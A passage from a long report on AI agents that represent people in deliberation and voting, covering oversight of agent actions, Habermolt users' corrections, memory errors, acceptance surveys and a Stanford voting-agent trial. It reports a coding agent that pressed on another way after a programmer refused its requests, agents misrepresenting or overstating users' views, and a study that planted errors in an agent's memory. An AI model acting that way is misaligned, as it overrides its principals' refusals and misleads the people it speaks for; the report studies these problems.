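| Standing rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, yet people approved 46% of them. Accurate flagging is therefore not enough if the alert doesn't explain why the action might be wrong. The standing rules did worst, mainly because people chose "ask" for 81% of them and then said yes when asked. Participants reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, so a platform can't rely on satisfaction surveys to judge whether oversight works.

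These results warrant caution. Some of the unrequested actions were arguably helpful, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people approved. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the standing-rules group, which makes comparisons between that group and the others less reliable.

The evidence from other kinds of agent applies only partly to deliberation platforms. Ines can judge a three-sentence opinion more easily than a programmer can judge an obscure command, because she only has to know what she thinks. But a programmer is usually at the keyboard, wants the task finished, and may find out about a mistake when the software breaks. Ines isn't there to interrupt her agent, and no malfunction alerts her when it misstates her views. People on a deliberation platform will probably review far less of what their agents say, but catch a larger share of the mistakes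 in what they review.

### What Habermolt's users corrected

Habermolt's records fit that expectation. Of the 91 people whose platform-run agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had revised one. Low and colleagues conclude that users barely use their power to correct. Some of the other 83 may have checked and found nothing wrong, but the published figures don't separate them from people who never looked.

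Across the platform, 82% of opinions have never changed. The other 18% is surprisingly high if only eight people made revisions. Agents can also update opinions during their scheduled runs, which may account for most of the other changes. The records contain exactly one ranking per agent per deliberation, which suggests that people were not correcting rankings. If so, their corrections to opinions probably didn't affect which statements won, because the platform counts only rankings.

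In 22 days of activity examined more closely, 13 users took 48 final actions, or about one per user per week. The count includes approvals of what the agent had done as well as corrections. A one-off email prompted some of these actions, so they are weak evidence of what people do unprompted.

The most useful records are 15 critiques in which users told their agents what was wrong. They came from 12 exchanges, each about one person's opinion in one deliberation. Nine exchanges ended with the user saving a new version, and three ended with the user giving up. About half of the critiques followed the one-off email, for which the researchers had picked actions likely to misrepresent someone, so the critiques can show what kinds of mistakes agents make but not how common each kind is.

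Some users thought their agent had overstated a claim. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure, and another changed "always expose" to "generally expose", with narrow exceptions for national security. Others wanted to add something their agent had left out. One agent had argued for keeping AI models proprietary for safety reasons, and its user wanted to allow open-source models too, after a delay. One person objected to the expert jargon, writing, "I don't even know what this is saying."

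The prompt that forbids hedging may have caused the overstatements and perhaps some of the omissions, but nobody has tested this. The agents might have overstated things anyway, or their memories might already have lacked the qualifications. Habermolt could find out by giving a random half of its agents a prompt that permits doubt, then asking all their users the same question about whether the opinion is too strong.

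Asking the agent for a rewrite didn't always solve the problem. One user objected to an opinion in favour of world government by pointing out that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. In the new version, the agent conceded the historical point but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up. In two of the nine saved versions, the user had made substantial edits by hand, including whole qualifying sentences.

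Coding agents can cause a similar frustration. One programmer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent carried on in a different way. The researchers recommend letting people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A deliberation platform could ask whether the user objects to the conclusion, the reason or the wording. If the conclusion is wrong, the agent should start again from the user's own words without seeing its earlier draft. The platform could also hide a disputed opinion, and leave the agent's ranking out of the count, until the user accepts a new version.

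### One action a week by email

Habermolt brings people back mainly through a weekly email, which links to the one action that an LLM judge rates most likely to misrepresent them. If 15% of the 20 actions Ines's agent takes each week are wrong, it makes three mistakes, and the email links to at most one of them.

| How the platform picks the action | Mistakes shown in ten weeks, out of 30 | If she opens one email in four |
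|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| With a judge that always finds a mistake | 10 | 2.5 |
| With the same judge, when every mistake repeats an error in the memory | 0 | 0 |

Even a perfect judge leaves 20 of the 30 mistakes in place. The judge in the last row does worse than choosing at random because it checks actions against the memory, so it misses every mistake that came from the memory.

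Errors in memory can also persist. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in an AI agent's memory. By the end of the conversation, 80% of the distorted records were still there, and 97% of the wrong answers cited them as evidence. Distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or images still supported the right answer. The test covered only 20 scenes and one model, but it supports keeping Ines's own words beside the agent's summary and having the judge read both.

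The email could show her both an opinion and the memory entries behind it. It could also occasionally include a request to confirm an entry that many opinions depend on. If one false entry caused all three of the week's mistakes, correcting it would prevent them from recurring, so the request would be more useful than a review of any single opinion.

Some emails should show an action picked at random. They would catch few of Ines's mistakes, but across many users they would let the platform estimate how often its agents are wrong. If 200 people check a random action and 30 reject it, the error rate is about 15%, assuming the people who reply are typical. Habermolt's existing emails can't provide this estimate because Habermolt deliberately picks suspicious cases for them.

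Sending more emails would help only up to a point. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising agents wears down the abilities people need to supervise them, through fatigue, complacency and overload. Asking Ines three short questions about issues she cares about would probably help more than sending her a list of all 20 actions.

### Mistakes and changes of mind

When a user rewrites an opinion on Habermolt, the edit doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood them or they have changed their mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking the user to choose between "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind".

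Suppose a user's agent recorded in March that she supports an outright ban, and in June she tells it that she doesn't. If she has changed her mind, the March opinion was accurate when the agent filed it. The platform should update her position in open deliberations, leave finished ones alone, and keep the old entry as a dated record. If the agent misunderstood her, the entry was never true. Every opinion that relied on it is suspect, including those in finished deliberations, and the platform should count a mistake against the agent.

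Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, built this distinction into an agent's memory. Their system marks an outdated value as "superseded" and one that was wrong from the start as "contradicted", and it deletes neither. In one of their examples, a client's budget rises from $30,000 to $50,000, and the user later says that the increase was an error. The memory keeps the link between the two figures, so it can restore the first. In a test of such retractions, the system recovered the earlier value every time, while a memory that overwrites old values never could.

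Political views are less clear-cut than budgets. Ines might say both that her agent exaggerated her view in March and that her view has changed since then. A text box beside the two buttons would let her explain, and the agent could save what she wrote as a new quotation.

The platform can't take the two answers entirely on trust once they have different consequences. If only an agent's mistake can reopen a finished deliberation, someone who dislikes the result has a reason to blame their agent. Dated quotations would also help, because the platform could check what the person had said at the time.

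Recording changes of mind would also help to evaluate Habermolt, because deliberation is supposed to change people's views and Low and colleagues can't tell whether Habermolt does. The second button would at least show how often users report a change, and they could then be asked what prompted it.

### Correcting what the agent has already said

Most corrections on Habermolt also update the agent's memory, but Ines would still have to find and edit each earlier opinion herself. The more active her agent has been, the longer that would take. Low and colleagues expect this problem to grow if people start making more corrections.

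Deleting the false entry isn't enough. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) explains that an error can shape an agent's later work, which the agent then turns into new memories. These copies of the error remain after the original is deleted. On Habermolt, an agent could create such copies by reading its own opinions and then saving "new" information about Ines.

One remedy is to record which memories depend on which others. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a system that follows these links whenever a memory changes. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the system marks the old address as superseded and flags memories that depended on it, such as restaurant suggestions, as needing verification. It leaves unrelated memories alone and keeps superseded ones to answer questions about the past. The idea goes back to "truth maintenance" systems of the 1970s, which withdrew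 a conclusion when its supporting premise failed.

In a test with 300 questions, removing this step raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also supplied the links themselves, whereas a deliberation platform would have to work out which entries had shaped an opinion. The platform could make this easier by recording which entries it gave the agent each time. This would produce some false alarms, since the agent may have ignored some of the entries, but Ines could dismiss these alarms quickly.

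Finding the affected opinions is easier than fixing them. *MemShift* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, correctly recalculated fewer than half of one set of stored values after the information behind them changed, even when it had complete evidence. Larger models may do better, but the result is a reason not to let an agent rewrite a dozen old opinions unsupervised. The platform could flag them all at once, draft replacements and let Ines approve them as a group. If there are too many for her to read, the platform should start with those that affect open deliberations where her ranking could change the winner.

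It should also have her agent redo the affected rankings, or her votes will still reflect the mistake. Statements that other agents wrote after reading her original opinion are harder to correct. They may represent many people by then, so Ines shouldn't be able to withdraw them, but the platform could tell those agents that an opinion they relied on has changed.

### When to close a result

A result that can always be corrected suits a group that wants to track its members' current views, such as an online community discussing its rules. A council that has to sign a contract needs a final result, and so do residents who need to know which decision to challenge.

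Cardano lets representatives change their votes while a proposal is open, but it counts them at fixed times five days apart, so everyone knows which count matters. A proposal with enough support takes effect at the next of these times, and one that still lacks support after about 30 days expires.

A deliberation platform could follow a similar schedule. Agents would rank the final statements, and the platform would publish a provisional winner and send each person their agent's ranking to check. It would close the count after perhaps two weeks. The delay with a veto would apply to the whole deliberation instead of every action, so Ines would have one important ranking to check and would know what was at stake.

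Habermolt's figures suggest that most people won't check their rankings, so waiting two weeks may achieve little. The platform should report how many people confirmed their rankings, and count the result both with and without the unconfirmed ones. If the same statement wins both times, the case for closing is stronger. If the winner changes, the council should know that the result depends on unconfirmed rankings. The people who confirm are likely to be more engaged than the rest, so their count shouldn't automatically override the full one.

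Mistakes also matter more when the result is close. Suppose 1,000 agents prefer the consent version to the outright ban by 520 to 480. If 21 of the agents in the majority had their people's preference backwards, correcting them would reverse the result to 499 against 501. If 15% of rankings were wrong, 150 agents would be mistaken. Their mistakes might cancel out, but agents that share a model could easily err in the same direction. A result of 800 to 200 would stand even if all 150 mistakes favored the winning side.

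If someone changes their mind after the count closes, their new view should go into the next deliberation, and the original result should stand. But a platform could reopen the count if there are enough proven mistakes to change the winner. It would also need a deadline for reopening, set before anyone acts on the result. If the council has already signed the contract, the platform can publish the corrected count, but the council may have no practical way to undo the decision.

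## Experiments and surveys on whether people accept being represented

People may reject a platform's result because they wanted to speak for themselves, even if the platform counted every ranking correctly. After their agent-only experiments, Anthis and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which people tried being represented by an agent and compared it with two alternatives.

### Speaking in person, through an agent or to a single AI

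The researchers recruited American adults online, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation, and kept the 746 who passed an attention check. Each participant went through three processes in random order, with a different AI policy topic each time, such as deepfakes or AI in education. The task was again to divide a budget between four priorities.

In direct discussion, the participant joined a chat with four AI agents playing invented people, and the Policy Writer redrafted the budget after each of three rounds. In the second process, an agent asked the participant for their views, asked two follow-up questions, and then took the participant's place in the same kind of chat. In the third, the single-AI baseline, the Policy Writer interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews, and drafted a budget alone.

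After trying all three, participants rated their satisfaction with each from 1 to 10. Direct discussion averaged 7.6, representation by an agent 6.9, and the single AI 6.1. The table gives the differences as effect sizes, in standard deviations. Its last column shows the agent's gain over the single AI as a share of direct discussion's gain over the single AI.

| Measure | Agent above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share of gap closed |
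|---|---|---|---|
| Final comparison, 1 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 53–58% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

In their summary, Anthis and colleagues report that agents recovered 68% of the satisfaction gap, the highest of the three satisfaction figures. The 68% comes from a questionnaire with items such as whether the process was "pleasant to use". The final comparison seems a better guide, because participants had tried all three processes by then and rated them side by side. On average, they rated the agent 0.8 points above the single AI and direct discussion 1.5 points above it, so the agent recovered 53% of the gap. Dividing the effect sizes gives 58%, and rounding could explain the difference.

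All of these percentages depend on what counts as full participation. "Direct discussion" here meant one person arguing with four chatbots, with no other humans. The agent would have closed only a third of the gap (0.8 out of 2.4) if a discussion among people had averaged 8.5, but all of it if that discussion had averaged 6.9. The second case is plausible, because participants split evenly when asked to compare having an agent with joining a discussion among humans. However, they had to imagine that discussion, and may have expected arguing about politics with strangers to be worse than it is.

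Fairness ratings for direct discussion and the agent did not differ significantly. The plausible range for the difference is −0.01 to 0.12, so direct discussion may have had a small advantage. Only one of the five fairness questions was about how much influence the participant had over the outcome. The others covered consistency, bias, accurate information and ethical standards, where speaking in person should matter less.

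### Assertive agents and participants' complaints

The researchers also randomly varied how cooperative each agent was. Participants whose agents were less cooperative, and so pushed harder for them, leaned more towards representation over direct discussion than the average participant did. They also leaned more towards the single AI over direct discussion, although their agent took no part in either, so some of the effect may be chance. If the effect is real, people have two reasons to want a less cooperative agent, since in the simulations such agents also brought the group's budget closer to the one their person wanted. If a platform lets users choose this setting, many will probably make their agents less cooperative.

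One participant complained that their agent had been "steamrolled". Another felt they had "no agency" in the discussion after such a short interview, and some wanted people to stay involved after the start. Others were glad to avoid a harsh debate or found it hard to keep up with the chatbots when speaking for themselves. About 80% were moderately or extremely worried that people would manipulate agents to gain influence.

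Few of the complaints were about accuracy. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said. Differences in these judgements explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between discussing directly and using the agent. Some people apparently want to speak even when an agent represents them accurately, so better interviews won't satisfy them. A platform could let them take over from their agent partway through.

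People may also overestimate how accurately an agent represents them. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in the UK help design agents to represent them on household energy. Each filled in a background survey, then spent about an hour correcting and testing a description of themselves. Most came to feel well represented, and some thought the agent put their preferences better than they could. But when participants and their agents separately answered questions about five new scenarios, such as when to charge an electric car, their answers matched only some of the time. The agents' answers were more like one another, more decisive and more abstract than the participants' answers.

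Fell calls participation a possible "overtrust engine", because helping to build an agent makes people trust it whether or not it is accurate. The study had only twelve participants, too few to show how common this is. But few people have settled views on energy tariffs, or on most of what a council decides, so they may not notice when an agent is forming their opinion instead of reporting it. A platform should therefore compare the agent's answers with the user's own, as well as asking users whether they feel represented.

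### What an absent person doesn't learn

Suppose Ines had gone to a meeting about the social media ban and sat next to a father whose disabled daughter has most of her friends online. She might have changed her mind or found a better argument for the view she already held. When her agent goes instead, only the agent reads the father's argument.

Some critics think that what people lose by not deliberating themselves matters more than anything the group writes. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, cite studies in which people who deliberated learned more about the policy, moved towards more moderate and considered positions, and felt less hostile to their opponents, with lasting effects. They also worry that people who leave their opinions to an AI will become worse at reasoning for themselves.

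An agent that changes its position during the debate doesn't make up for this. Jang and colleagues replayed the South Korean nuclear deliberation with agents, and agents that debated did not consistently come closer to the real panel than agents that each wrote alone. Those agents knew very little about the people they represented, but even a well-informed agent that revised its position correctly would leave Ines with her old view and a vote she might not understand.

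Anthis and colleagues measured part of what people lose when an agent deliberates for them. Participants divided the budget themselves before and after each process. Their own allocations changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points in direct discussion and 13.9 when an agent represented them. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it might suggest that people represented by an agent change their minds about 90% as much as people who take part directly.

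That would be too optimistic, because the experiment had no group that only filled in the budget twice. People rarely give exactly the same numbers again, even if nothing has happened in between. If this accounted for 10 points of the change in each group, direct discussion would have added 5.4 points and representation 3.9, or 72% as much. A changed budget also doesn't prove that someone learned anything, since a person who has just read the group's final budget may copy it.

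The participants must also have been following their agents' discussion, because they were asked after each round whether they liked the process so far and why, and one saw their agent being steamrolled. The 13.9-point change in views therefore comes from people who watched their agents deliberate, as do the satisfaction ratings. A Habermolt user may see nothing of a deliberation except one action in a weekly email, and this experiment doesn't show how much that person's views would change or how satisfied they would be.

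Low and colleagues suggest that users may still change their views after reading the winning statement or a summary of what their agent did. The Korean deliberation is some evidence for this, because the small rise in support for the reactors came while the panel was studying the information, before discussion began. However, individual changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the totals.

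If much of deliberation's effect comes from reading the arguments, a platform can offer some of it to people who were away. It could send Ines the father's argument in his own words and ask whether it changes her ranking. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to watch the whole discussion, read a page of the best arguments, or see only the result. A fourth group would answer the same questions twice with no deliberation in between.

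### Helping people deliberate instead

In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI should help people deliberate rather than do it for them. It could summarise long discussions, translate, keep the tone civil, and ask people to explain their reasons. In one experiment by Enríquez, an AI asked people to spell out the arguments for their own position without adding any information. Their positions became less extreme, mainly because they got better at seeing other perspectives, and they felt no less in control than people in the other groups.

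They also distinguish between AI that finds agreement among statements people have written and AI that writes the agreement itself, which they think risks taking people's place. Pol.is is the first kind. They cite the Habermas Machine elsewhere as an example of what AI can contribute, but it is the second kind, as is Habermolt.

In liquid democracy, people can hand their vote to someone else, who can pass it on again. In experiments, this did worse than having everyone vote, and worse than letting people abstain. Participants were bad at judging whom to trust, and a few delegates gathered too much influence. These results are less convincing as evidence against delegating to AI agents than against delegating to people. An AI agent normally carries only one person's vote, so influence wouldn't build up in the same way, though it could build up in the underlying model if thousands of agents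 ran on the same one.

Supporters of AI-assisted deliberation and supporters of delegating to agents disagree most about whose time is scarce. Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI-assisted deliberation can grow because each extra participant costs little more than computing power. That solves the organiser's problem, but participants still have to find a free evening. To critics who say online discussion is inferior to meeting in person, Enríquez and colleagues reply that it includes people who would otherwise be left out. Supporters of delegation can make the same argument for people who don't have time to go online. But people represented by an agent get a say without the practice in reading and arguing that they would get from joining an online discussion.

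Using AI only as a facilitator doesn't guarantee public acceptance. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a February 2025 survey of 1,850 people, chosen to reflect the German population by age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in a deliberation, such as checking facts or summarising arguments, with three randomly assigned to an AI and three to a human. After each description, they said how interested they would be in joining a session of that kind.

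People were less interested when an AI did the task, and they expected the deliberation to be worse. This negative reaction was weaker among people who saw AI as beneficial and stronger among those who saw it as risky. The survey didn't cover agents that represent people, but the same divide may well apply to them. In the American experiment, people who used AI more and liked it more were happier with all three processes. If people who distrust AI stay away, their views will be missing from the result however accurate the agents are, so a platform would need to give them another way to take part.

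AI can also help people practise deliberation. Ravi and colleagues built Agora on the idea that finding consensus is a skill people learn through experience and feedback. They had 44 American students draft policies with it and offered a $50 bonus to those whose drafts had the most predicted support. Everyone could see how edits to the text changed the predicted support. A randomly chosen group could also hear interviewees explain their reasons in clips of 60 to 90 seconds.

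The students who heard the reasons reported understanding other perspectives better, and their policies acknowledged more viewpoints. This could mean they had become more skilled, or only that they had more viewpoints in front of them while they wrote. Researchers could tell which by taking the tool away and asking both groups to draft a policy on a new topic. The recordings might also help on a deliberation platform. While checking her agent's ranking, Ines could listen to a voice clip of the father talking about his daughter, which would probably affect her more than a line in a summary.

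### What surveys find

Surveys reach people in more countries, but many respondents have never tried what the questions describe. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public input on AI, used the ninth round of its Global Dialogues to ask about AI in community decisions. The 1,103 participants came from 69 countries, but they were all online and 67% were under 35, so the survey isn't a representative poll. Both the published results and the table paraphrase the questions.

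| Role for AI | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| An AI helps people understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% |
| An AI decides on people's behalf | 3.7% |
| An AI writes the person's arguments | 30.6% |
| An AI represents the person's arguments | 26.6% |
| An AI attends a meeting in the person's place | 9.5% |
| Common ground found by an AI becomes the basis for new rules | 13.5% |

The first two rows show how people would most like a community to make decisions. Another 8.4% wanted a human to decide for them, so people aren't just objecting to machines. The next three rows show what people would be comfortable with. An agent on Habermolt both represents someone's arguments and takes part in their absence, but support for those two descriptions differs by 17 points. A survey on AI representatives could get very different results depending on which description it used.

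These figures look far less favourable than those from the American experiment, where representation averaged 6.9 out of 10. The experiment's participants had tried being represented, and nothing depended on the outcome. They were also not offered the option that half of the survey's respondents preferred, an AI that explains the issues and leaves the decision to them. The most useful change to a repeat of the experiment would be to add this option, with an AI that briefs people and helps them prepare to speak for themselves.

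The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports on the sixth round, which asked 1,000 participants from around 70 countries about AI agents in general. About eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission before acting in high-stakes matters such as money or medical care, even if that makes them slower. Yet people who supervise coding agents approve nearly everything the agents ask to do. If a platform constantly asked Ines for permission, it would be doing what most people say they want, but she might not read the requests.

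The Collective Intelligence Project has no obvious reason to make AI representatives look unpopular. In *AI + Democracy*, Siddarth (2025) speaks for the organisation and proposes personal agents as part of democracy's infrastructure.

### Why a correct prediction isn't a mandate

In the sixth round, 38% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. In the ninth, 36.6% did, about ten times the share who wanted an AI to decide for them. Many people evidently judge how well someone would decide separately from whether they have the right to decide. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. A common reason was that humans, unlike AI, have to live with the consequences.

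Other evidence supports this, although the questions differ. Gudiño-Rosero cites a 2019 survey of 2,576 people in eight European countries, in which 25% favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. He also describes Tama, a city near Tokyo, where voters could back an "AI mayor" but support fell in later elections.

The same distinction lies behind the objection that predicting someone's choice doesn't give an agent permission to act on it. If Ines's accountant correctly guesses which charity she would support, he still can't send it her money. Likewise, an agent that predicts her ranking perfectly still needs her permission to submit it. Fell separates acting for someone, where success means the person feels well served, from standing in as them, where success means matching what they would say or do. A deliberation agent does both, and matching what a person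 would say or do doesn't authorise it to act for them.

Supporters can answer that Ines gave permission when she signed up and set her agent's schedule, and that elected politicians don't ask voters before every decision either. But politicians campaign on a programme, explain their votes in public and can lose their seats. Ines may not know that her agent has joined a deliberation, and users rarely correct their agents on Habermolt, which gives little sign that they hold them to account. Low and colleagues warn that if agents misrepresent people, they could distort decisions while making participation look broad, and the people affected may never notice.

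The platform's owner also needs a mandate. Weinberg (2026) points out in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that private companies with no democratic mandate decide which voices a tool brings forward and how it frames a choice. He adds that people need to see how their contribution shaped the result and be able to report any misrepresentation by the tool. Otherwise they have to trust a process they can't check. A platform could meet part of this demand by showing each participant what the result would have been without their ranking.

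The strongest reply is that many people would otherwise have no voice. This is persuasive for discussions that nobody can afford to convene, but less convincing when people stay away because they expect the authorities to ignore them. In the ninth round of the Global Dialogues, 48.7% of respondents said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say was that their view wouldn't change anything. An agent would save those people time without giving them any more power. A council might even use the agents' results to justify holding fewer public meetings, which would leave people with fewer chances to speak for themselves.

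Some people might take part themselves with a little help. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey, 77.2% of respondents said a personalised AI report on how a decision would affect their household would make them more likely to participate. People often overstate such intentions, but a council could test the idea cheaply by sending the report to a random half of residents and comparing turnout between the two halves.

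A platform could also ask for separate permissions to argue and to vote. The agents in the American experiment could argue but couldn't accept or reject proposals, and the Policy Writer set the final budget. The participants' ratings therefore show how people feel about an agent that argues for them, and they may feel differently about one that votes.

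## Trials and plans in which agents cast votes that count

There is little evidence on agents that cast binding votes. The most detailed trials were held in 2026 with a class of thirty undergraduates at Stanford's Graduate School of Business, and the results bound nobody outside the classroom. Plans for agents that vote for investors and for members of online organisations are more ambitious, but most have not been carried out.

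### Ten shareholder votes in a Stanford class

A week before training their agents, the students voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals. According to *Training AI to Govern for Us*, they did not know that their teachers would use the answers as a test. In class, each student talked to an agent about how they would vote and why. The software put the student's answers from this conversation word for word into the agent's prompt, with no fine-tuning. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

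On average, the agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two agents matched all ten votes, and their students had trained them in very different ways. One student answered about twenty questions, noticed that they were repeating subjects, and told the agent to ask ten quick questions that she would find hard. The agent then moved on to gun control and healthcare. The other student answered only a handful of questions, then had the agent challenge his views and summarise what it was learning so that he could react.

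Three more students tried other approaches. One answered five questions at length, telling the agent what rules to follow on each subject, what evidence to use and what exceptions to make. Another let the agent lead, then asked what it had assumed about him. It answered that he wanted transparency rather than restrictions, a principle he had never stated but recognised as his own. The last had the agent read the newsletters she followed and write a statement of her values from them. The write-up gives no scores for these three.

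The teachers think hard questions and debate are the most promising methods, but they want to repeat the test. Ten votes per agent are far too few to rank the methods. An agent that is right 75% of the time would get a perfect score in about 6% of such tests. The agents averaged 62%, and if all thirty had that chance of getting each vote right, about 3% of classes would produce two or more perfect scores. The write-up's odds of about 1 in 4,600 for two perfect scores are the wrong comparison because they assume the agents flipped coins.

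Some agents were therefore probably more accurate than others, but this may be because their students had more predictable views. Because the students chose their own methods, researchers can't separate the effect of a method from differences between students. To reliably tell a method that gets 62% right from one that gets 72%, they would need about 340 votes for each method. That means randomly assigning at least 34 students to each, with ten votes per student.

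The conversations may also have contributed little to the 62% average. If most students agreed on some proposals, an agent that always voted with the class majority could have done as well without knowing anything about its student. The write-up doesn't include that baseline.

The students voted before the conversations, a design choice worth copying. The teachers found that people were often unsure what they thought, and that it sometimes felt as if Claude was doing the thinking for them. If the students had voted afterward, a match between their votes and the agent's might have shown only that the agent had persuaded them.

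### A legislature where agents traded votes

The next week, the class put the agents into a simulated legislature to vote on the three proposals that had divided the students most. Each agent had 100 tokens and could make public statements or pay other agents for their votes. Once an agent sold its vote, the software cast that vote as agreed, whatever the agent wrote afterwards. Students could read their own agent's reasoning on a private screen, but they couldn't redirect the agent or veto its decisions.

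One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the tokens on the other two. The student said this trade was the part of the session closest to what he wanted. Nobody had told the agent to trade across issues, though a single case could be luck. The agent that voted against its student throughout made no deals and gave no clear reason for its votes. Another agent switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. That student suspected she had taught it what she believed but not how strongly she believed it.

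Many agents paid tokens to others that already agreed with them. In a chamber of 30, a side with 14 votes has to win over two opponents to reach a majority, and paying its own supporters brings it no closer. Such a payment can still make sense, because an accepted deal fixes the vote and stops rivals from buying it, but students watching the payments saw no coherent strategy. The tokens were worthless outside the game, which the teachers consider a central problem for such experiments.

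Agents have bargained over real goods elsewhere. The teachers cite Anthropic's Project Deal, in which agents for 69 employees made 186 deals worth roughly $4,000, and participants were generally satisfied. They also cite research in which smaller models got their owners worse terms, often without the owners noticing. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent bargains.

Even skilful trading can harm the group. Suppose Ines and two others vote on two proposals, which would leave each of them better or worse off by these invented amounts.

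| | Ines | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | +5 | −1 | −6 |
| Second proposal | −1 | +5 | −6 |

If everyone votes on the merits, both proposals fail by 2 to 1. If Ines's and Ben's agents agree to support each other's proposal, both pass. Ines and Ben each gain 4, but Carla loses 12, so the group is worse off by 4. Anyone reading the result would also think that two of the three people wanted each proposal. If Carla lost only 1 from each proposal, the same trade would leave the group better off by 6.

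A platform meant to find out what people think should therefore probably ban vote trading. Trades are easier to defend in a body that has to settle several issues as a package, provided the body publishes the trades.

### Priorities, trades and limits

The teachers conclude that, besides how its person would vote on each issue, an agent needs to know what that person would fight for, what they would give up to get it, and what they would never accept. Almost none of the class's agents had these last three things. The following example shows what this information might look like for Ines.

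| What the agent records | Ines's answer | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Out of 100 points: 70 for parental consent, 20 for age checks, 10 for school phones | Spending all its influence on school phones |
| Acceptable trades | Would back a phone ban in schools in return for parental consent | Refusing a good deal or accepting a bad one |
| Fixed limits | No law that makes her son register with the state | Giving way under pressure or for payment |

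An agent would have to ask people directly which trades they would accept. Park and colleagues' two-hour interviews did not help agents predict how people would share money or cooperate, so a general conversation is unlikely to reveal these preferences.

Fixed limits should be in the software as well as the prompt. The class used code to hold agents to the deals they had accepted, and similar code could have blocked any deal to sell a vote that a student had marked as not for sale. When code can't determine whether a new proposal breaks a limit, such as whether an age check amounts to registering with the state, the agent should stop and ask the person it represents.

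### Agents for people who invest through funds

People who invest through a mutual fund own shares indirectly, and the fund's manager usually votes for them. Some managers now offer pass-through voting, which lets investors influence how the fund votes their portion. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) explains why this has changed little. Investors typically choose from a short menu of ready-made policies, such as an environmental or a faith-based one, and have to accept everything in the policy they pick. In a pilot by the fund company Vanguard, only 2% of eligible investors opted in. To vote on each proposal separately, investors would have to read hundreds of proposals a year, and each investor would have only a tiny share of the vote.

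Fulay, who also led the study of delegate and trustee agents, proposes with his co-authors that each investor have an agent. It would ask about their background and views when they join and again before important votes. Open questions would let them explain exceptions, such as an investor who supports climate measures except in the industry where they work. The agent would then estimate the probability that its investor would back a proposal, and the fund would combine the estimates:

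support = sum of (investor's share of the fund × probability that they would vote yes).

The fund could split its votes in that proportion or cast them all with the majority. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to round each probability to a yes or a no before combining them, but this choice can reverse the result. Suppose three investors own 60%, 30% and 10% of a fund, and their agents give probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9 for a yes vote. Without rounding, support is 0.24 + 0.27 + 0.09 = 0.60. With rounding, the largest investor's vote becomes a no, and support is 0.40. Rounding treats a weak guess as a firm vote. Without rounding, an agent that has no relevant information and answers 0.5 still contributes half a yes, so the fund should leave such agents out.

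Inaccurate agents would also affect the two ways of voting differently. Suppose investors favour a proposal by 70% to 30%, and their agents are right 62% of the time, as in the Stanford class. If the agents are wrong equally often in both directions, the fund will measure support of about 55% (0.7 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.38). A fund that casts all its votes with the majority would still vote as most investors want, but one that splits its votes in proportion to measured support would cast too few in favour.

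As safeguards, Fulay and colleagues want investors to be told how their agent voted and why, to be able to correct it, and to have enough access to the system's criteria to contest errors. They also warn that the law on who is responsible for an agent's vote is unsettled, that agents may serve some groups less accurately, and that similar algorithms could all move in the same direction. Investors might also stop paying attention, but only 2% take part now, so the loss would be small.

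A fund should send investors the agent's intended vote before the company counts it, so that investors can still correct a mistake. This is especially important because Fulay and colleagues hope that agents will eventually predict how people would vote with more time and knowledge, which would make the agents closer to trustees than delegates. Fulay and colleagues suggest researching ways to show people these predictions for approval. They have not run a trial, but they propose checking the agents' accuracy by comparing predictions with investors' real votes, much as the Stanford class did.

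### NEAR's plan for an AI delegate

Some online organisations give votes to people who own their digital tokens. One is House of Stake, which makes economic decisions for the NEAR blockchain. On joining the NEAR Foundation, Rettig announced in *Transitions* that the project would build an AI assistant for human delegates and an AI delegate that would take part itself.

Jack Laing's draft *AI Governance Product Roadmap* set out three stages in which agents would first support people's decisions, then make decisions on their behalf, and finally coordinate people. Token holders could use ordinary language to give an agent different powers on different issues, and only humans could veto what agents had agreed. The final version, NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap*, scheduled a dashboard for the end of 2025, a delegate for early 2026, and, for the following quarter, an agent that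 adds and removes committee members.

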